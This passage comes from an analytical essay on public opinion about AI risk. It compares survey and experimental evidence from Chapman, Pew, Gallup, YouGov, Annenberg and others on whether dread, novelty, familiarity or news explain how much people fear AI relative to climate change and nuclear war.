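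Extinction polls are weak evidence for or against the influence of dread on these rankings, because pollsters asked what was *likely* to cause extinction. Nuclear war ranks above AI in every one of these polls, and nuclear weapons are at the extreme end of the dread dimension, so the results are consistent with an effect of dread. But a person could also answer "nuclear war" because thousands of warheads exist, without feeling any particular dread.

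Novelty explains the rankings less well. AI is the newest threat on these lists and comes at or near the bottom, while 25 percent of the British respondents who wrote their own answers named asteroids and other cosmic events, which are among the oldest hazards. The previous section suggested that people in 2017 needed some picture of the harm before they could fear a new technology, and the same may be true here. Most people can say how an asteroid or a nuclear war would kill them, but in 2023 or 2024 probably fewer could say how AI would. This explanation remains a guess because none of the pollsters asked respondents how well they could picture each threat.

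These rankings are also two or three years old. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll from September 2026 in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That question is looser than Rethink Priorities' 50-year question because it uses "could" and mentions no deadline, but the rise from 22 percent to about two thirds is large enough that AI would probably get more than 4 percent of single picks today. It is harder to say how much more, because a poll about AI alone doesn't show whether people's expectations of nuclear war rose as well.

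### Threats rated one at a time

The GovAI survey asked respondents to rate threats separately rather than against each other. It defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each respondent saw five of the 15 risks, chosen at random and shown one at a time, and judged how likely each was within ten years and how bad it would be.

AI still came last for impact. Its impact was rated "severe" or "catastrophic" by 35 percent of respondents, compared with 37 percent for synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) and 69 percent for weapons of mass destruction. AI came second to last for likelihood. Harmful consequences from AI had a more than 60 percent chance according to 28 percent of respondents, while 45 percent gave a failure to address climate change the same odds.

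Part of AI's low impact score comes from respondents who answered "I don't know", who made up 15 percent for AI and 9 percent for climate change. Excluding those answers raises AI to 41 percent and climate change to 47, which narrows the gap but leaves AI last. As early as 2018, about as many respondents expected a catastrophic impact from AI (14.6 percent) as from climate change (14.3 percent). AI ranked lower because fewer people chose "severe", the next step down.

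GovAI's descriptions of the risks make it hard to attribute the rest of the ranking to dread. Respondents read about weapons of mass destruction "killing large numbers of people" and infectious diseases leading to "widespread deaths", but the AI item mentioned only "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". Wording can't explain the whole ranking, because 64 percent expected a severe or catastrophic impact from water crises, whose description mentions damage to health but no deaths. Still, the wording favored the weapons item, which weakens the survey as evidence that people dread weapons more than AI.

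The same problem makes it hard to tell whether newness on its own produces indifference. The two newest technologies on the list, AI and synthetic biology, had the two lowest impact scores, but both their descriptions used the same abstract phrase, "intended or unintended consequences". Cyberattacks, another danger from computers, were described concretely, in terms of economic damage and lost trust in the internet, and 61 percent of respondents expected the impact to be severe or worse.

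The Elders' poll, taken six years later, asked whether each item was a significant threat. Sixty percent said yes for AI, which seems high compared with the extinction polls. Climate change scored only about 1.3 times as high as AI, against 2.2 times in YouGov's British poll and more than six times when British respondents wrote their own answers. The polls differ in countries and subjects as well as format, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but the direction makes sense because people who judge each threat separately don't have to choose between them, as Friedman's respondents did.

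Nuclear weapons do not belong in that ranking. The poll asked whether people saw them as a source of insecurity, and 58 percent did, but some people think their own country's weapons keep them safe. The figure therefore does not show that the public considers nuclear weapons slightly less threatening than AI. The Elders' summary places pandemics below nuclear risks even though the figure for pandemics was 71 percent, so the summary must be based on something other than a comparison of those two figures.

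AI scored higher in the same survey when the questions named a particular harm. Eighty-one percent were worried about job losses from automation and 80 percent feared cyberattacks driven by AI, about 20 points more than the share who considered AI itself a significant threat, and more than the 76 percent for climate change. Worrying about something is not the same as calling it a significant threat, but the difference in wording alone seems unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

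### Chapman's lists of fears

Respondents to the Chapman survey can also report as many fears as they like. Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025) says that a survey company questions 1,000 to 1,200 people from an online panel designed to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

In 2025, "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Replacing People in the Workforce" ranked 17th of the 67 fears, at 49.2 percent. "Global Warming and Climate Change" ranked 18th, at 48.8 percent, which is effectively a tie, while "Climate Change Impacting Where I Live" ranked 34th, at 41.5 percent. The first climate item is the fairer comparison because the AI item is about workers in general, not the respondent's own job.

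A difference of eight points between two phrasings is normal in this survey. In 2025, 49.9 percent feared a "Terrorist Attack" and 42.0 percent feared "Terrorism". The year before, the figures were 52.7 and 43.3 percent. Probably few Americans meant to distinguish between the two. A gap of a few points between AI and another threat on the same list may therefore reflect only the wording.

On the one AI question that Chapman University has repeated, fear of AI has stayed level with fear of climate change for three years. Chapman's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) put fear of AI replacing workers at 46.8 percent and fear of global warming at 47.7 percent. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that fear of AI replacing people at work again ranked just behind climate change in 2026. Chapman's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and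 Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) gives no 2024 figure for the AI question, as if it were new in 2025, but the 2024 list includes it. The 2.4-point rise in this fear between 2024 and 2025 is within the margin of error.

In 2026, the researchers added separate questions about fear of AI for the first time, according to Ayhan in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of a news report on the survey. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, putting AI in the top ten for the first time. Neither item is on the 2024 or 2025 list, so respondents in those years could not have ranked these fears in the top ten.

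Neither item concerns extinction or mentions death. A respondent who fears that AI will harm politics may be thinking of faked videos of a candidate. The result is compatible with the 4 percent in Rethink Priorities' poll, because a person can be quite sure that AI will damage elections but won't kill everyone.

Asking more questions about AI also gave it more chances to rank highly. The 2026 list had at least five items about AI, covering politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships. Marketplace introduced its report by saying that Americans were more afraid of AI than of climate change. The AI fears about politics and the economy did rank above climate change, but those about jobs and relationships ranked just below it, so the same survey could have supported the opposite headline.

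Small changes in the scores could reorder much of the 2026 ranking, since third and tenth place are only 4.6 points apart, at 51.9 and 47.3 percent. Tangermann's headline said Americans were more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer, but the survey item was about loved ones becoming seriously ill. It scored 51.8 percent, 0.1 points below AI harming politics and two points above AI hurting the economy.

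AI's third place also owes something to a fall in other fears. Eight of the fears in the 2026 top ten were on the 2025 list, and seven of them had lower percentages than a year earlier:

| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| Loved ones becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| Loved ones dying | 55.3% | 50.6% |
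| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| Terrorist attack | 49.9% | 47.3% |

A score of 51.9 percent would have put AI harming politics 13th in 2025, and 49.7 percent would have put AI hurting the economy 17th. But that comparison may rank the AI fears too low. People's loved ones did not become much healthier between the two surveys, so a fall across such unrelated fears suggests that the 2026 respondents were less inclined to say they were afraid. If so, the 2025 respondents might have given the AI items higher scores. Ashley Kranjac, a Chapman sociologist whom Tangermann quotes, warned that the top ten gives an incomplete picture because many fears had declined.

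Mixing up ranks and percentages can lead people to explain changes that didn't happen. Biological warfare and terrorism climbed into the survey's top ten fears, but only because other fears fell further. The percentages for both were lower than in 2025. Yet Ayhan reports that Christopher Bader, the sociologist who founded the survey, suggested that a general sense of uncertainty might be behind rising fear of them.

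### Dread, news and the thing under threat

Bader's other explanation is better supported. Fear of another world war rose from sixth place to second, which Bader linked to the recent conflict with Iran. The 2.7-point increase is within the margin of error, but it is the only increase among the eight fears in the table, and the other seven fell by more than five points on average. The effect of AI news on the AI items is difficult to test in the same way, because the two that reached the top ten have no earlier scores. Chapman collected its data in the spring, so later events, such as the hardening of local opposition to data centres that Marketplace mentions, can't have raised the AI scores.

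The Iran conflict also allows a rough test of dread. If dread governed the ranking, people should have feared a nuclear attack by a country the United States had just been fighting far more than AI hurting the economy. But in the Chapman survey, Iran using nuclear weapons finished outside the top ten, close to climate change. In March 2026, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters how concerned they were about various issues. Iran getting a nuclear bomb, an extremely dreaded threat with heavy news coverage, only tied with AI, with 66 percent extremely or very concerned about each. Perhaps people thought damage from AI was more likely than an Iranian bomb. The AI items do share a few features of dread risk, since nobody can opt out of the economy or keep AI out of an election alone, but Chapman's researchers asked only how afraid people were, not whether they felt in control.

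A simpler explanation fits the Chapman figures better, which is that people were mostly reacting to the thing under threat. Two AI items scored close to ordinary fears about the same subjects. In 2026, 49.7 percent were afraid of AI hurting the economy, and 50.6 percent were afraid of economic or financial collapse, an item that didn't mention AI. On politics, 51.9 percent were afraid of AI harming the political process. Fear of corrupt officials has topped the list for years, and in 2024, 51.7 percent were afraid of the outcome of the next presidential election.

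Jobs fit less well, because 49.2 percent feared AI replacing workers in 2025 while 44.6 percent feared being unemployed themselves. But the unemployment figure is unreliable for comparison. It rose from 30.1 percent in 2024, and fear of being unable to pay off college debt rose from 22.2 to 43.1 percent over the same period. Jumps that large probably come from a change in who answered the questions or how the researchers counted the answers.

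If respondents are reacting mainly to the subject of each question, such as politics or the economy, the Chapman results are weak evidence on whether AI frightens people more than climate change does. They would show that Americans are anxious about politics and the economy, and that about half believe AI could make both worse, or at least report fearing it when asked. A good test would ask half the sample about "AI harming the political process" and the other half about "foreign governments harming the political process", then compare the answers. Without a comparison like that, nobody can tell how many of the 51.9 points are due to AI.

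AI ranked lower in the Fox News poll, which listed more everyday problems, than in the Chapman survey, even though its 66 percent was higher than any AI score in Chapman's. Concern about AI had risen in the Fox poll, but it was well below concern about inflation (86 percent), healthcare (81 percent), gas prices (80 percent) and unemployment (73 percent). Chapman's 2025 list included sharks, needles and public speaking, which make it easier for AI to look like a leading fear.

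The Chapman survey includes an item that comes close to measuring novelty. "Technology That I Don't Understand" frightened 22.2 percent of Americans in 2024 and 25.9 percent in 2025, when it ranked 57th of 67 fears, between walking alone at night and small, enclosed spaces. Almost twice as many people that year feared AI replacing workers. A technology's strangeness therefore seems to frighten far fewer people than a definite harm it might do. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they don't understand a technology, which would lower the figure, but probably not by enough to close the 23-point gap.

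One pattern in the 2026 data fits the idea that novelty breeds fear. Among people who never used AI, 55 percent were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 46 percent of those who used it at least once a week. The survey cannot establish whether using AI reduced people's fear or whether less fearful people were more willing to use it.

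## Whether familiarity with AI lowers fear of it

Chapman University's finding that people who use AI every week fear it less than people who never use it fits a common belief that people stop fearing new technologies once they get used to them. The belief is hard to test because "familiar" can mean that a hazard is old, that people know about it, or that they use it themselves. A hazard is often familiar in one of these senses but not the others. Most Americans have lived with nuclear power all their lives, but few know how a reactor works and almost none have run one.

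The 1978 questionnaire recorded two kinds of familiarity, whether a hazard was old or new and how well the people exposed to it knew the risk, but not personal use. A hazard's age had almost no relation to its perceived risk, and nuclear power still ranked second for perceived risk in 2013. Most people first tried a chatbot after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it is too early to say how AI's reputation will change as it ages. Researchers can already study knowledge and personal use of AI, which have both grown quickly.

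### Concern during five years of spreading use

The longest yearly series comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its latest survey reached 3,488 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has a shorter series on whether AI does more harm than good.

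| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, more concerned than excited, all adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Same question, ages 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Same question, ages 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Gallup, more harm than good, all adults | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| Same question, ages 18 to 29 | | | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

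Almost all of the national rise in concern happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the public first got to try the technology. Concern then stayed level while use spread. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 33 percent of adults used chatbots in 2024 and 49 percent in 2026, although Pew worded the question differently in the two years.

Overall concern stayed level between 2023 and 2026, but it rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Familiarity might explain the fall, but it would then have to explain the rise among younger adults.

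Gallup's series comes closest to showing the predicted decline in fear. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, then rose eight points in a single year. For the prediction to explain this reversal, knowledge of AI would have had to fall, but the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent over the last year but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

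YouGov has found a steeper rise in concern. In December 2024, 35 percent of Americans expected AI's effect on society to be positive and 34 percent expected it to be negative. A few months later, 30 percent expected a positive effect and 40 percent a negative one. In YouGov's September 2026 poll for *The Economist*, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

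YouGov and Pew could both be right, because the three answers to Pew's question show which way a person leans but not how strongly. Someone who goes from mildly uneasy to alarmed gives the same answer both times. A question about whether risks are "very serious" shows that change.

Familiarity also does not easily explain why concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. If use drove opinion, the two sides should differ in how much they use AI, but they barely do. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), 20 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans had not used AI in the past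 month, and about a third of each had used it many times or almost every day. Party is only a rough stand-in for ideology, but a one-point difference in use cannot account for a 24-point difference in the share of people who think the risks are very serious.

### The Annenberg test of novelty

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, tested whether people dislike AI because it is new. They reasoned that, if so, views should improve as AI became part of ordinary life. They surveyed 1,555 American adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025, and compared the answers with views of science in general and of climate science.

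People rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover whether scientists in a field are credible, unbiased and prudent, and whether the field corrects its own mistakes and benefits people. AI scored below both science in general and climate science in each year. Its worst score was on a prudence item about unintended consequences, where lower means worse. AI scientists scored 2.26 on this item in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, against 2.85 for scientists in general in 2025 and 2.99 for climate scientists in 2023. Worry about unintended consequences is closely related to the lack of control in dread risk.

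Overall views of AI science did not change significantly over the year, and Walter and colleagues concluded that the negativity was more than a passing panic about a new technology. The evidence for that is suggestive, but a year is a short time for judging whether a panic will pass. Views may also have improved slightly, since 12 of the 13 scores for AI rose and the average change across all 13 was an increase of 0.06. The largest rise was on whether AI science benefits the respondent personally, from 3.15 to 3.34, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. Only the trustworthiness score fell, from 2.99 to 2.97. Americans therefore seem to see more personal benefit in AI than before, but not to trust the people who make it any more.

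If a single feeling governed all 13 answers, as the affect heuristic implies, trust should have risen as personal benefit grew, and it did not. But the scale measures trust in scientists, and someone can distrust AI companies' researchers without being afraid of AI.

### Users are calmer, but why?

Chapman's finding that frequent users worry less is typical. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 17 percent of people who used AI tools every week expected AI to harm society, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. In the June and July 2026 Annenberg survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 40 percent of light users and 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month.

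Demographics explain only some of the difference in attitudes between people who use generative AI and people who don't. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses a 2024 survey to compare users and non-users of similar age, gender, race, education, income, region and political ideology. Users' odds of giving a more negative answer were about 42 percent lower than those of similar non-users (log-odds coefficient −0.539, odds ratio about 0.58).

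A single survey that finds AI users less worried than non-users can't by itself show that using AI lowers fear, because people choose whether to use it. Suppose half the public starts out relaxed about AI and half starts out worried. People from both halves might try chatbots and become more relaxed, or only the relaxed half might try them, with nobody changing their mind. A later survey would find calm users and worried non-users in both cases. Statistical controls don't solve this, because the survey did not record people's earlier attitudes to AI. Some researchers instead treat attitudes as influencing use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), a study of British survey data, uses concern about AI's effects on mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs to predict who uses it.

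National trends cannot rule out a calming effect from using AI, even a large one. If use calms people, national concern should fall as use spreads, whereas if calm people choose to use AI, concern should stay level, as it did in Pew's surveys. But suppose use caused the entire 33-point gap that YouGov found between weekly users and everyone else. The share of adults using chatbots rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, so national concern should have dropped by about 0.16 × 33, or five points. Some other source of worry would need to add only five or six points to produce the level trend that Pew recorded. This calculation is rough because it mixes two pollsters' questions and two definitions of use.

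Age groups show the opposite pattern. In the Annenberg survey, 34 percent of people aged 65 and over had not used AI in the past month, against 15 percent of adults under 30. Yet 30 percent of the older group expected a negative impact, compared with 47 percent of the younger group. Something about being young evidently outweighs any reassurance that comes from using AI. This reversal depends on what the pollster asks, since older people are among the most concerned on Pew's question about daily life.

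### Experiments and panels

People normally choose whether to use AI, but researchers can get around this problem by assigning its use at random. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. About half were told to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it.

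Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more worried about their jobs and more negative about AI. Instead, the ChatGPT group felt no greater risk to their own jobs, had more positive attitudes to AI and were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity. They also became more supportive of social policies that protect people from hardship. The researchers attributed this to concern for others, as people saw a gain for themselves and disruption for everyone else.

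A smaller experiment found a narrower effect. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), some of the 220 participants held a short conversation with a chatbot in April 2023, when many people had never tried one. The conversation reduced fear of that chatbot and of AI in concrete uses such as medicine, but not fear of AI in more abstract or speculative areas. It also did not change people's hopes for AI.

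The experiments may disagree because the smaller one, with 220 people, could not detect a modest effect, or because finishing real work with ChatGPT improves people's opinion of it more than chatting with it does. The larger study also recruited only people who already had ChatGPT accounts, who may have been more inclined to like it. Both experiments took place in 2023 and gave people a single session, and Haslberger and colleagues asked for opinions during that session. The experiments are good evidence that trying a chatbot can calm people that day, but they tell us little about the effect of using one for three years.

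To test whether familiarity lowers fear of AI, researchers need panel studies, which interview the same people more than once. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share expecting a negative impact from AI fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3, so there was no clear change. The panel was large enough to detect a big shift, since opposition to new local data centres rose by 12.5 points. But it was a poor test of familiarity because AI use did not grow; the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent.

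Even within that survey's panel, people's choices about whether to use AI can distort comparisons between users and non-users. In the spring, 46 percent of non-users and 47 percent of light users expected a negative impact. By the summer, 54 percent of non-users and 40 percent of light users did. Some light users who disliked AI may have given it up and become non-users, which is a simpler explanation than light use having become reassuring. The groups are small, so chance could also account for some of the change, and Annenberg did not publish how opinions changed among people who stopped using AI.

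*ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* summarises a two-wave survey that began before ChatGPT's release and ended after it. Views of AI in health care became more cautious overall, but people who had tried ChatGPT were more likely to move from being undecided to expecting benefits. This held after the researchers adjusted for people's initial views, which a single survey can't do, and it strengthens the case that use has some effect. However, the undecided people who tried ChatGPT may already have been warming to AI in health care.

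Ehrhardt's conference abstract *From Creepiness to Delegation* may describe the study design best suited to this question. The study interviewed Americans six times between late 2024 and mid-2025. It compares each person with their own average to test whether someone who finds AI less creepy than usual in one wave trusts it more in the next. The abstract gives no results. The panel also shrank from 1,007 people to 434, and people who lost interest in AI may have been the first to leave.

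### Using a chatbot is not knowing the harm

The calming effects in these studies mostly apply to the tool people tried. This may explain why wider use has not lowered national concern, because using a chatbot makes people familiar with chatbots, but their fears are about something else. The Annenberg survey of June and July 2026 can be used to test this because it asked about separate areas of life as well as AI's overall impact.

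| Share expecting a negative impact over ten years | Not used in past month | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

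Heavy users of AI are far less worried than non-users about its effect on education, where many have probably seen what a chatbot can do. On jobs and privacy, the two groups are equally pessimistic. Non-users were more likely to answer "not sure", and without those answers they are more pessimistic by about seven points on jobs and five on privacy. Those gaps are still small compared with the gap of more than 30 points on AI's overall impact. Using a chatbot teaches people little about who keeps their data or whether their employer will still need them in five years. If calm people simply chose to use AI, one might expect them to be calmer about everything, so this pattern is some evidence that experience itself matters, though only on questions it can teach people about.

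Experience can also replace one worry with another. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed staff at a state transport department through a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Fewer worried about accuracy and privacy afterwards, but among those whose engagement held steady or improved, the share worried about problems such as over-reliance and loss of skills rose from 20 to 43 percent.

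Knowing more about AI, as distinct from using it, seems if anything to raise fear. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) found that people who knew more forms of AI saw more risk in letting it make medical decisions. Its findings also suggest that regular use of chatbots and health tools lowers perceived risk, so the same person can be subject to both effects. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found a similarly mixed pattern when it grouped people by how long they had used AI. Those with six or more years' experience were less uncomfortable with technology in general than those with a year or less, but more afraid of AI revolting against humans. People who were using AI six years ago probably include many who work with it, so the difference may reflect who they are more than how long they have used it.

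The clearest case of people learning about the feared harm itself is a Harvard University study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It compared 89 people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after they attended an event on the subject. The average rose by six percentage points, and 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer raised it. Sixty percent of those who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimate, compared with 22 percent of those who knew a lot.

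Before the event, though, the people who knew a lot gave estimates much like everyone else's. If learning the arguments raised estimates permanently, theirs should have started higher. Perhaps the effect wears off within weeks, or perhaps the people who attended were already similarly worried. Either way, the study is better evidence of how people react to a persuasive evening than of how lasting knowledge affects their estimates.

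### A hazard that keeps changing

A second explanation is that people cannot get used to AI because it keeps changing. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 2 percent thought it was developing too slowly. They also notice the progress. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI did worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for medical advice.

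On this view, someone who grew comfortable with a chatbot that wrote clumsy emails in 2023 has to get used to AI again when a system can do a day's programming. That would explain why Gallup's measure improved for two years and then reversed. But concern should then have risen in every age group, and it fell among people aged 50 to 64. A survey could test the idea directly by asking every year how new AI seems, a question like the one the 2013 study used for nuclear power.

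### News and warnings

The third explanation is that people hear more bad news about AI as they use it more, some of it from the companies that build it. Sheera (2026), in *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals*, recalls that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. That prediction concerns people starting their careers, the group whose opinion has changed most. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in Pew's surveys, and their general concern rose by 16 points.

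The timing fits, but young people have other reasons to worry, including their own search for work. Using the tools has also given some of them doubts. Pew reports that under-30s are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. If liking AI lowers fear of it, bad experiences with it should raise that fear.

Evidence on how news about AI affects people's views is mixed. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) found, in an experiment with 1,491 Americans, that participants trusted the AI advances they learned about less than other scientific advances, so hearing about progress in AI does not reassure people the way hearing about other science can. Walter and colleagues found that people's choice of news outlets and their ideology together explained only about 7 percent of the variance in views of AI science in 2025, against 49 percent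 for climate science in 2023. People who used more social media were, if anything, slightly more positive about AI scientists.

This counts against the idea that a few hostile outlets are turning their audiences against AI. Coverage could still have a broader effect, because when every outlet carries the same story about job losses, comparing their audiences cannot reveal its influence.

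## Experiments that change how a threat is described

Haslberger and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without ChatGPT. Other researchers have used random assignment to test whether describing a threat differently changes how people judge it.

### What the word "nuclear" changes

Slovic and colleagues inferred from correlations that dread, more than deaths, put nuclear power near the top of lay rankings. *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea by giving people death figures and hiding the names of the energy sources from some of them. The study asked 1,226 Americans to design the country's 2050 electricity supply from wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, coal, and coal with carbon capture. The mix had to meet all demand and halve the industry's emissions. According to Grist, an environmental news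 site, participants set each source's share with sliders in an online game that showed how many deaths to expect from pollution and power-plant disasters. Half saw the names of the sources, and the other half saw only "Technology 1", "Technology 2" and so on.

The people who saw the names gave nuclear power a share 6.6 percentage points smaller. Abdulla and colleagues describe this as 40 percent less nuclear generation, which is hard to reconcile with other reported figures. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) gives nuclear power's share without the names as just over 25 percent of US electricity, so a 6.6-point drop would leave about 18 percent, a cut of roughly a quarter. The 40 percent figure makes more sense as an increase, because Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes the fleet that people chose without the names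 as about 40 percent larger than the existing one, or about 40 more large plants.

Abdulla and colleagues attribute the gap to dread, but the gap includes the effect of everything else the names brought to mind. The word "nuclear" may have made people think of cost or radioactive waste. The experiment also hid or showed all six names together, and the shares had to add up to 100 percent, so nuclear power may have lost some of its share because people liked the words "solar" and "wind". Hiding only the word "nuclear" would not have solved this, since participants could have worked out which source was missing.

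Both groups had the same death figures, including deaths from disasters, but naming the energy sources still changed people's choices. Those who knew which source was nuclear gave it about 18 percent of the supply, close to the share it already had. Dread seems to have made them want less nuclear power than the figures alone would justify, but it didn't make them reject it.

Researchers could repeat this test with driverless cars, which have a safety record. Extinction by AI has no death figures to show in place of the name, so experiments on it have to vary the warning instead.

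### Extinction warnings and present harms

Some AI researchers and company heads have warned since 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Critics reply that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

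Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large an impact each would have.

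The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study 1, February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2, May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3, June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
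|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, scale of 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same, scale of 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, scale of 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same, scale of 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harms, scale of 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, scale of 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The only result that favours the distraction hypothesis is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = .051), and the larger third study found a small change in the opposite direction. In the first study, reading about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, argues that worries about AI usually reinforce one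 another. The affect heuristic would predict the same, since a warning that makes people feel worse about AI should make all their judgments of it more negative.

The warnings had a modest effect even on the fear they were meant to raise. On the scale from 1 to 5, fear rose by 0.25 to 0.28, which is 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3 percent and was not significant after the correction. With or without catastrophe headlines, people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms.

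The impact ratings are harder to interpret. Participants rated the impact of catastrophic outcomes about the same as immediate harms, although the question asked them to suppose that each outcome had happened. Perhaps many gave lower impact ratings to outcomes they thought unlikely. If so, the ratings partly measured perceived likelihood and are a poor guide to how bad people think an AI catastrophe would be.

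Ratings of catastrophic and immediate risks also formed separate factors, which supports the suspicion that the public does not treat "AI" as one hazard.

Hoes and Gilardi studied individuals, but critics of extinction warnings often worry more about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, accepts the experiments as evidence against the idea that such warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Budgets and parliamentary time are limited, so a warning could divert resources from addressing present harms even if nobody worries about those harms any less.

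### Does worry about one threat use up worry about another?

The distraction hypothesis is a special case of the finite pool of worry, the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Elke Weber developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why concern for the environment rises and falls. Researchers later used it to explain why concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession. If the idea is right, growing fear of AI should reduce fear of climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

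Polls that ask for a single greatest threat can't show whether concern about AI reduces concern about other threats, because any gain for AI has to be a loss for something else. Testing this requires separate ratings of each threat before and after a new one arrives.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into the COVID-19 lockdown. Three of their four measures of how serious climate change seemed did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. For the United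 Kingdom alone, 42 percent chose climate change and 43 percent chose COVID-19.

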